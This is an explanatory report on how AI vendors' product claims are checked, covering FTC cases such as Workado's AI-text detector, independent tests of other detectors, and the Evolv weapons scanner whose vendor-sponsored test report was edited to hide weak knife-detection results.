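# Vendor Claims and Independent Audits of Deployed AI Products

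## What vendors claim, and what counts as an independent check

Vendors, the companies that sell or license artificial intelligence (AI) products, publish claims about how well those products work. The products include software that ranks job applicants, alarms for hospital wards, weapons scanners and general-purpose chatbots. A claim may be a single accuracy figure or a broad assurance of safety. Buyers often struggle to judge these claims because the vendor usually holds the test data and the code.

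Regulators have investigated vendors, a few laws oblige companies to commission audits, and academics and journalists have run their own tests. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits outsiders with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic bias, and with the lawsuits, recalls and redesigns that followed. Coverage is still limited, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Testers also tend to pick products that already look doubtful, so the claims they test are not a representative sample of all claims.

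### Five kinds of claim

What would count as a check depends on what the vendor said. Most claims fall into one of five kinds:

- A capability exists. Cox Media Group, a US media company, sold a service that supposedly targeted advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices, according to the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices US advertising.
- The product is accurate. Workado advertised a detector that could tell AI-written from human text with 98 percent accuracy, the FTC reported.
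- The product is fair. IntelliVision said its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias", a claim the FTC challenged.
- The product brings a benefit. Microsoft advertised that 67% to 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive after some weeks.
- The product is safe or secure. IntelliVision also said that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video image, according to the FTC.

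Different vendor claims call for different evidence. A tester may be able to tell whether a product has a capability by looking inside it. Testing an accuracy claim requires items whose correct answers the tester already knows. Testing a fairness claim also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and some agreement on what "fair" means. Showing a benefit requires comparing people who use the product with people who don't.

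Safety claims are the hardest to check. The vendor claims that something will not happen, even when somebody tries to cause it. One successful attack can refute that claim, but it remains unproven however many attacks fail. Some safety claims are also too weak to be worth checking. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", so they want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own words.

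A vendor can make several kinds of claim about one product, and a review may support some but not others. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for US advertising, reviewed Microsoft's marketing of Copilot in 2025. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that Microsoft had reasonable support for its claims that Copilot can summarise and draft documents. Microsoft's productivity percentages came from a study of how productive users felt, which NAD thought was a poor fit for an objective claim. BBB National Programs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists the formal outcome as "Substantiated In Part / Modified-Discontinued In Part".

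### Who checks, and how

Product standards classify checks by who carries them out. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* defines a first-party check as one done by the maker, a second-party check as one done by the customer, and a third-party check as one done by a body independent of both. The international definition in Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) also requires independence from the provider and from "user interests", but it does not mention payment.

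Writers on AI use the same terms in other ways. If a vendor hires an accounting firm to audit its hiring software, the firm can qualify as a third party under the product-standards definition. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class it as a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would class it as an external auditor and reserves "third-party" for people the company did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *AI auditing* (2024) would class it as an internal auditor. Raji and colleagues note this inconsistency and advise readers to look at the actual arrangements. From here on, this report uses "third party" in the broad sense of anyone who neither makes nor uses the product, whoever pays them. The label therefore does not guarantee independence, since payment can sway an auditor.

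Raji and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison of a product's behavior with stated expectations, standards or claims, so a product can pass an audit against a weak standard. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include a qualified party's review of a company's records and activities. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. Raji and colleagues add that work by academics, journalists and non-profits has exposed many of the known failures but by convention doesn't count as an audit, although it does count under the broad sense of "third party".

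External validation, a method from medical statistics, tests a finished model on data from places or people that played no part in building it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that performance often looks excellent on the development data and much lower on a separate dataset, even one from the same population. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review, found such a decline in most of the studies that allowed a direct comparison. Even one good external result is not conclusive. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* treats a single external study as a snapshot of one place, one period and one group of patients.

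The US National Academies define reproducibility as a second team getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as a second team getting consistent results from new data gathered to answer the same question. An outsider who re-runs a developer's published test with the same questions and settings is checking reproducibility. That can expose a mistake or an invented score, but it can't show that the product works on anything else.

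As a regulator, the FTC has the legal power to subpoena testimony and documents (FTC, 2025) and to require written answers (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This gives it more access than most academics get, but its investigations are generally non-public. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's future conduct, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. The company can be fined up to $53,088 for each breach of a final order.

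The FTC also asks a slightly different question from a scientist, which is whether the company had evidence for a claim before making it. US advertising law requires this for objective claims (the requirement is called substantiation), so the FTC can object to a claim without proving it false.

### Four verdicts

A claim is *confirmed* if it held under the conditions the vendor advertised. The best evidence is a new test by an outsider, on the sort of material a buyer would use it on, with a result that matches or beats the published figure. A review of the vendor's own evidence, such as the one behind NAD's finding on Copilot's summarising and drafting, also counts but carries less weight.

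A claim is *narrowed* if it held only under narrower conditions than the vendor advertised. Copilot is an example here too. NAD found that customers might not realise that Business Chat, one part of the product, needs manual steps to produce results that Copilot produces directly inside a particular Microsoft application. It asked Microsoft to disclose these limits.

*Contradicted* means that a claim failed a test of what the vendor promised. Workado promised 98 percent accuracy across all types of text, and testing found about 53 percent on non-academic text. If the company had promised 98 percent only for academic writing, that test would have been irrelevant to the claim.

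An FTC complaint is an allegation, and if the FTC alleges only that a vendor lacked evidence for a claim, the claim may still be true. A claim counts as "contradicted" only if a test result or other fact shows it to be false. The FTC had such evidence against IntelliVision's claim that its facial recognition software had "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market". According to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the agency used public test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 as of December 2023.

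The last verdict, *untestable*, applies when outsiders could not test a claim, either because they lacked access or because the claim was too vague. *AI auditing* observes that auditors with no formal tie to a company typically struggle to get the information they need. Most outside evaluators of AI models have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the outputs but not inspect the model's internal workings. That is often enough to measure an error rate, but it is little help in testing claims about how a company trained its model or how well it protects the model. An untestable claim may still be true, and a claim that nobody has tried to test has no verdict yet.

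### What an accuracy figure means

Many accuracy claims concern some kind of detector, a product that sorts items into true cases (an AI-written essay, a patient with an infection, a bag with a knife in it) and non-cases. A detector can miss a true case or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure blends the two mistakes. Three other measures keep them apart:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
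- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

The person who has to act on an alarm mostly cares about positive predictive value, which a vendor can't promise in advance. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that statisticians generally consider sensitivity and specificity stable for a given test, while predictive values shift with prevalence, the proportion of items that are true cases.

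Suppose a detector is right on 98% of true cases and 98% of non-cases, and 5% of items are true cases. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are true cases, and the detector flags 49 of them. The other 950 are non-cases, and it wrongly flags 2% of those, which is 19. It has raised 68 alarms and 49 are right, or 72%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

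The same detector, run on 100,000 items at different prevalences, gives these results:

| True cases among the items | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 1,900 | 72% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

The detector is "98% accurate" throughout. A vendor that tests it on an even mix of cases and non-cases can honestly report that 98% of its alarms were right. A customer who then uses it where one item in a hundred is a true case will find that two alarms in three are wrong. (At that prevalence a device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, which says something about accuracy as a measure.)

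Many detectors give each item a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the score sets off an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Suppose the customer with 1% prevalence raises it until specificity reaches 99.9% and sensitivity drops to 80%. Out of 100,000 items, the detector now raises 800 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 89% of its alarms are right, but it misses 200 true cases where it used to miss 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does.

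Vendors and researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. *Externally validated models for first diagnosis and risk of progression* defines it as the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models on the same data, but a buyer can't work out from it how many alarms will be false. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows three tests that have the same AUC but differently shaped curves, so they trade misses against false alarms differently.

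### Why a claim and a test can disagree

When an outside test falls short of the advertised figure, the vendor may still have been honest. Likewise, the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) says that when a research result fails to replicate, further investigation is needed to learn why.

The first thing to look for in an independent check is probably different data. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the FTC alleged that the model behind Workado's detector had learned to classify only academic content, while customers were submitting marketing copy. This limits how far anyone can rely on sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a product, since they hold steady when new items resemble the old ones but can fall sharply otherwise.

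A vendor may also report results at one threshold while the customer sets another, so their published figures can differ for what looks like the same product, even though both are correct.

Sometimes the two sides count different things as an error. IntelliVision never defined "bias", so FTC Commissioner Ferguson argued that the company had to substantiate every reasonable reading of the word, according to an article on Mondaq. The 53 percent figure in the Workado case is also ambiguous. In the FTC's analysis, it refers to "non-academic AI-generated text", which would make it a sensitivity and leave open how often the detector flagged human writing as AI-generated. In the agency's press release, it refers to general-purpose content, which suggests overall accuracy. The timing of a prediction can matter too. According to the delirium review, a model predicting the next 12 hours may look stronger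 than one that predicts at admission, partly because it uses data on the patient's condition from closer to the event.

The product may also have changed since it was tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings remain valid. A vendor can fairly object that an old test covered an earlier version, but the same objection applies to the vendor's own old tests.

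Some claims are false. According to the FTC's complaints, Cox Media's listening service used no voice data, and Cox Media and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring the three companies to pay a total of $930,000.

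## The FTC's cases over false AI claims

The FTC has brought cases against sellers of AI writing detectors, advertising services, a "robot lawyer" and get-rich schemes with AI in the name. It brought all of them under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that applies to AI companies as to any other advertiser.

### How Section 5 reaches an AI claim

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would matter to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. In a comment to the FTC summarising the test, the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the agency doesn't have to find a customer the claim fooled.

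Under the substantiation rule, the FTC can challenge an objective claim such as "98% accurate" by showing either that the claim is false or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it. The FTC used both grounds in a single count against Workado, the company that sold the AI-text detector, alleging that the accuracy claim was false or misleading "or was not substantiated".

The FTC can also bring a case over an unfair practice, even if the company made no false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

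Most of the AI cases have ended in settlements. The FTC's staff investigate, draft a complaint and show it to the company. If the company wants to settle, it signs an agreement containing the order it must obey. The commissioners vote on the agreement, publish it for 30 days of public comment, and then vote again on whether to make it final. Some cases go to federal court instead, but those can also end in a settlement, with the agreed terms set out in a court order.

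A settled allegation is weaker evidence than a court's finding because nobody has tested it against a defence. The company typically "neither admits nor denies" what the FTC alleges, and it may settle only because going to court would cost more. At trial, the company could call its own experts, and a judge would have to decide whose evidence was better.

Courts may overturn even the rulings the FTC makes in contested cases. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an order the agency had issued in-house against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, the problem the court identified doesn't obviously extend to negotiated settlements.

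The weight a settled allegation deserves therefore depends on the evidence the FTC cites for it. In the Workado case, the FTC cited public test results.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, had its AI Content Detector online by November 2022. Users pasted in text, and the tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how machine-written it looked. From September 2023 to August 2024, the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. On its website, it advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and described the detector as "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more".

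According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and had not built or trained it. Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Sivesind and Winje, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on spotting machine-written academic text. They report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that they trained the academic detectors on 20,000 examples from a set of research abstracts. According to the FTC, people wrote half of the training abstracts and ChatGPT wrote the other half. The students used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries for this model, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

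The students also ran the tests that the FTC relied on. They tried the model on items that they had kept out of its training, and they published the results:

- On research abstracts, it was right 98.2% of the time.
- On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, its best accuracy was 74.5%.
- It caught 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic text.

Both the academic results and the lower figures were public. The FTC alleged that Workado took its advertised figure from the academic results and never tested the detector on the marketing copy and other everyday writing its customers submitted.

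According to the complaint, the 53 percent is the detector's sensitivity, meaning the share of AI-written text it caught, and not its overall accuracy. In the FTC's press release, an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh for the product as a whole, since a coin would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% sensitivity come from the same test, and half of the items in it were human-written, then the detector correctly passed about 96% of the human-written items (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). The coin comparison is fairer for marketers who wanted to know whether anyone would spot their AI-written copy, because they cared about how much AI text the detector missed.

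The press release also described the testing as independent. The students were independent of Workado, but they had made the model, so this was not third-party testing in the usual sense. Their role as developers probably makes the result more believable, because developers have little reason to publish poor scores for their own work. The "contradicted" verdict holds up without relying on the FTC's authority.

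Workado could have used a model closer to its own description. Sivesind and Winje also published detectors trained on both abstracts and Wikipedia introductions, and the best of these had an F1 score of 0.997 out of 1 on Wikipedia text (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). The AI-written half of that Wikipedia material came from GPT-3, an older model, so the score doesn't show that the detector would have worked on text from Claude or GPT-4.

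### What the order requires of Workado

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, lasts for 20 years and involves no payment. Workado may not make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence only has to be recent enough by the standards of the field. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* describes a slightly stricter rule, under which the company must test again every time it makes a claim.

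Workado must keep the data and documents behind any such evidence, including records of how it kept training data out of its tests and why it thinks the test data suits the way customers will use the product. If the company had asked in 2023 whether its test data suited customers' use, it could hardly have advertised the 98.3% figure. It must also keep any results that cast doubt on its claims, and email its subscribers about the settlement.

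Buyers may not see any of this evidence. In May 2025, the FTC said the proposed order would require Workado to post on its website a statement about the supporting evidence. The final order contains no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one.

The order doesn't require an outside test either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked the FTC to make Workado submit its algorithms to independent testing, arguing that ordinary customers can't test an AI product themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, made a similar request. The FTC turned both down, replying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the ban on unsupported claims was protection enough. Workado can therefore choose its own testers, and the FTC can inspect the results on request.

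### Tests of other AI-text detectors

Later tests of Workado's competitors show that some software can reliably recognise AI writing, even though Workado's failed. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open-source one. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had each of four AI models write a matching set.

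The researchers' main results favor the detectors because, for each detector and genre, they picked the cut-off score that best separated human from AI writing in the same texts they were scoring. A customer can't do this without a large set of texts whose authorship is known. The researchers also reported results at fixed cut-offs, which are closer to ordinary use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of the same three products available in June 2026, using each detector's default verdict. It gathered 495 human passages by 99 established writers and had three newer models write AI passages, some from a short, plain prompt and others by imitating a particular author's style after reading five of that author's passages.

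| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off of 0.5: human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Same test: AI text missed, depending on the AI model | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Epoch AI: human text wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Epoch AI: plainly prompted AI text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Epoch AI: style-imitating AI text missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

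The error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram and GPTZero imply an accuracy of about 98% to 99.5% on an even mix of human and AI text. Workado's advertised figure was therefore plausible for an AI text detector by 2025, but Workado had no evidence that its own detector reached it.

Originality.ai's miss rate depended heavily on the cut-off. At 0.5, it missed 37% of the text written by Claude Opus 4, one of the four AI models. With the cut-off tuned to each genre, it missed 4% or less in every genre except restaurant reviews, where it missed just over 4%. Few customers would think to try the tuned cut-off for novels, which was 0.0032.

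The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. It shares a base model, RoBERTa, with the detector Workado used, but its makers trained it on the output of GPT-2, a much older system, so its errors are little evidence of how well Workado's detector works.

Pangram did well in both tests, which confirm that it rarely flags human writing. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* makes an unusually strong claim, a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000. Neither test is large enough to check that number. When a test finds no errors among n items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For 1,992 passages that is 0.15%, or about 1 in 660. Confirming a rate of 1 in 25,000 would take around 75,000 human-written academic essays without a single false alarm, and neither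 test included academic essays.

Claims about catching AI text need narrowing, because they depend on whether the writer is trying to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to look human. GPTZero then missed about half of them or more in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. But Epoch AI's style imitation got past Pangram 10% of the time, and 25% of the time in scientific writing. (Pangram sometimes labels a text as part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting those labels as catches would lower the 10% to 6%.)

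These results will age quickly because vendors update their detectors without notice. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race between detectors, AI models and rewriting tools, so they recommend routine public audits. Jabarian told the Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* podcast that detector websites advertise 99% success and "you have no way to know it" without running a benchmark like his and Imas's.

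### Missing capabilities and promised earnings

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold Active Listening, a service that supposedly eavesdropped on people to target ads. The service could be judged without a benchmark, since the FTC alleged that it used no voice data and didn't place ads accurately in the areas that customers wanted. The companies had also said that the people being listened to had opted in, meaning that they had clicked through the terms of service of various apps. In the FTC's view that isn't consent, so the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

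Cox Media Group must pay $880,000 and the two other firms $25,000 each to compensate the small businesses that bought the service. None of the three admitted wrongdoing, but the claim counts as contradicted because the allegation is still fairly strong evidence. An investigator can determine from records whether a service uses voice data.

Two cases from January 2025 offer less evidence, because neither settlement includes a measured error rate to compare with the advertising. DoNotPay settled allegations that it had made deceptive claims about an AI "robot lawyer", according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. The company accessiBe settled allegations that it had misrepresented its product's ability to bring a customer's website "into compliance", according to a concurring statement that the FTC (2025) published with the case. The FTC's cases over Evolv's weapons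 scanners and IntelliVision's face recognition also concerned performance claims.

Air AI sold business coaching and "conversational AI" that it claimed could replace human customer service staff. According to CFO Dive, the FTC alleged that the company and its owners promised customers that they "would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days", and took roughly $19 million from them through false earnings claims and refund guarantees. The settlement, announced in 2026, includes an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay, and they will pay $50,000.

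The FTC also called Air AI's performance claims unsupported, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a review by a lawyer at Holland & Knight. That doesn't show that the software couldn't hold a conversation, so the claim that it could remains unresolved. DiResta also describes the FBA Machine case, in which the company's owner allegedly guaranteed income from online shops that ran on AI-powered software.

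The table compares four of these settlements, with Air AI's two kinds of claim on separate rows.

| Company | Kind of claim | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged | Who tested the product | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Performance | 98% accuracy in telling AI from human text | Caught 53.2% of AI-written non-academic text | The students who built the model | None | Final order, August 2025 |
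| Cox Media Group and two partners | Performance | Ads targeted using overheard conversations | Used no voice data; resold email lists | No accuracy test; the FTC investigated what the firms delivered | $930,000 | Final orders, August 2026 |
| Air AI | Performance | AI that could replace customer service staff | Claims lacked support | No test cited | Included in the row below | Settlement, 2026 |
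| Air AI | Earnings | Tens of thousands of dollars back within 30 days | False earnings claims and refund guarantees | Not a question of testing | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable | Settlement, 2026 |
| FBA Machine | Earnings | Guaranteed income from AI-run online shops | Promised earnings never came | Not a question of testing | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended | Settled by August 2026 |

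The size of a judgment is a poor measure of how badly an AI product failed. The largest judgments concern earnings promises made to customers who paid large sums for a business opportunity, and a court could have reached the same result even if the software had worked perfectly. The Workado case involved no monetary judgment, but it is the only one of the four with a measured error rate.

### Why the FTC set aside its Rytr order

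In September 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant that included a feature for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool often added specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that subscribers could generate unlimited reviews. It concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, and charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving others the means to deceive. The final order, in December 2024, barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

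Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, had dissented. According to Inside Privacy, he argued that the tool had lawful as well as unlawful uses, and that nobody had alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. He also warned that such cases could discourage innovation and raise free speech problems. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson thought an unfairness charge required proof of substantial, unavoidable injury.

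In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC withdrew the Rytr order that December by a vote of 2–0. It decided that the facts in its 2024 complaint had never amounted to a violation, and that the order was therefore a burden without a legal basis. It cited no new facts about the product. A change of commissioners and policy could reverse the outcome, which is another reason for caution about treating any FTC complaint as a finding.

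Rytr's case does not belong in a count of false performance claims, because the FTC never accused the company of exaggerating what its product could do. If anything, the product worked as offered, and the FTC objected to what customers might do with the output. Workado's product, by contrast, was lawful and mostly harmless, but the company described it falsely.

The FTC has kept to this distinction since. It finalised the Workado order by a 3–0 vote in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan appeared, and the Cox and Air AI settlements came later. When it withdrew the Rytr order, the agency said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

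### The proposed policy statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply Section 5 to much more than advertised accuracy figures. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to explain how the law applies when AI developers change their models' outputs because of state laws.

Inside Privacy sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate and objective answers within the limits of the technology, and customers reasonably expect this. A company may therefore deceive customers if it deliberately steers its system towards some other goal without telling them. The FTC's examples of such goals include advancing an ideology, responding to political pressure, and avoiding liability under a state law. It names Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable when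 their customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory outcomes. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require conduct the agency considers deceptive.

Ordinary mistakes would not generally count as deception under the proposal, but according to DiResta, a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how likely its system is to make them. A company that steers its system towards another goal could protect itself by disclosing this prominently enough to change what customers expect, which fine print in the terms of service would not do.

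Outsiders would find this kind of deception much harder to establish than Workado's. They can count a chatbot's wrong answers by sending it questions, but they would usually need internal documents or access to the company's training process to tell whether those answers come from a technical limit or a design choice.

The proposal has critics of several political persuasions. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) calls the proposal a "legally unsupported attempt to expand the Commission's authority" and urges the FTC to withdraw it completely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wants it withdrawn. It and two other groups argued that the FTC was trying to regulate lawful speech, override state laws and push developers towards the administration's ideology. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*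 (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

Other commenters partly agree with the FTC. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that the state laws raise free speech problems, but urges the FTC to be restrained about its own authority under Section 5. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that customers deserve to know when a system pursues goals "materially different from the ones consumers reasonably expect". Sayyed thinks several parts of the statement rest on settled Section 5 principles, but others depart significantly from how the FTC has analysed such cases.

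The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote about it on August 19, and no final version appears to have followed.

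## Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner for the entrances of schools, stadiums, hospitals and other venues. The FTC challenged Evolv's advertising claims about detection, as it did Workado's. Unlike Workado, Evolv could cite a supporting report from a university research centre, although Evolv had helped to write it.

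### What Evolv sold

According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects hidden on people as they walk through. Evolv says its software can tell a gun from a set of keys by comparing these readings with stored "signatures" of weapons. If the system detects a possible weapon, it alerts the guards, who check the person. Everyone else keeps walking without emptying their pockets, so in theory a venue needs fewer guards and has shorter queues than it would with metal detectors.

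In its complaint, quoted by EFF, the FTC called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". Express detects only metal objects, and ones that aren't weapons can set it off. Its advantage over a metal detector therefore depends on how well its software distinguishes weapons from other metal objects.

According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. Peter George, then its chief executive, said in 2021 that Evolv had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Schools made up about half of its business, and over 800 of them had the scanners by the time of the FTC's complaint. A typical contract costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, which EFF puts at five times the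 cost of metal detectors.

### The university centre's test

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. People carried weapons and everyday objects through the scanner, and security professionals rated it from 0 to 3 on a list of requirements. NCS4's public report, published in March 2022, gave Express an overall score of 2.84. Evolv advertised this as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

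IPVM, a research firm that analyses security equipment, obtained a private version of the report through a public records request and shared it with the BBC. It is 52 pages long, compared with 25 for the public version, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that many types of gun set off the scanner every time, but it missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs and scored 1.3 out of 3 for them. The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

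Express missed knives in 10 of 24 walkthroughs, or 42%. With so few attempts, the true miss rate for similar knives could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. It would also vary with the type of knife, since Express missed some types every time. IPVM gives an overall detection rate of 53% for knives, while the BBC's and NBC's figures imply 58%. The scanner was on one of its highest sensitivity settings, so a venue using a lower one would probably miss more. Express also detected only 92% of micro-compact pistols, a popular type of small handgun.

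These results contradict the claim that Express detects all weapons. They support the narrower claim that it detects most guns, but that finding deserves some caution because Evolv was involved in the test.

### How Evolv shaped the published report

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts. IPVM is a harsh critic of Evolv, which had refused to let IPVM test the scanner, but the documents support most of IPVM's account. They show Evolv's influence at several stages.

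Evolv paid for the exercise. A draft agreement lists the company as "sponsor", and two people familiar with the costs told IPVM that the price was about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The public report did not mention the payment or the sponsorships.

Evolv also drafted the list of requirements and sent the final version a day before the test. The final report said only that Express could detect knives that were made of ferrous (iron-based) metal and longer than five inches. It didn't specify how often Express had to detect them. The test left out laptops and umbrellas, although laptops are a common cause of false alarms in schools. An early draft warned that such items "will produce false alerts", and an Evolv executive changed "will" to "may".

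The scoring hid the weak results. Detecting knives counted no more toward the overall score than displaying a red icon when the tablet lost its connection. The public report also combined eight weapons tests into a single average of 2.7. If one test scored 1.3, the other seven averaged 2.9, so a reader who saw only the 2.7 would have had no reason to suspect a serious problem with knives.

Evolv's executives worked through at least 14 drafts with NCS4. They used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score, the finding that "knives were not consistently detected" and an evaluator's comment that Express couldn't detect any non-ferrous metals, such as aluminium or lead. None of these appeared in the public version.

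NCS4 said that it used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that it kept control of the original document, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm, and NCS4 refused. Loof later told IPVM that Evolv had never asked for changes to the scores.

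The public report could mislead even if NCS4 never altered a rating, because Evolv had influenced what the evaluators rated, how the ratings were combined and which ones the public saw. NCS4 told IPVM that its exercises are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Evolv had advertised the report as such a validation, and the emails contradict its claim that NCS4 was "fully independent".

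Evolv's main defence is that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would give attackers "a blueprint". This argument has some merit, and the BBC chose not to report which knives got through. But Evolv could have published the 42% miss rate without naming the knives. The company also said customers and prospective buyers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. When the BBC later asked Evolv whether it had told schools about the knife results, the company didn't answer.

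### Missed knives in schools

On October 31, 2022, a student at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, stabbed another student several times with a knife that had passed through an Evolv scanner. The FTC says the knife was seven inches long, while BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* says it was more than nine. The district had bought scanners for 13 schools as part of a $3.7 million system.

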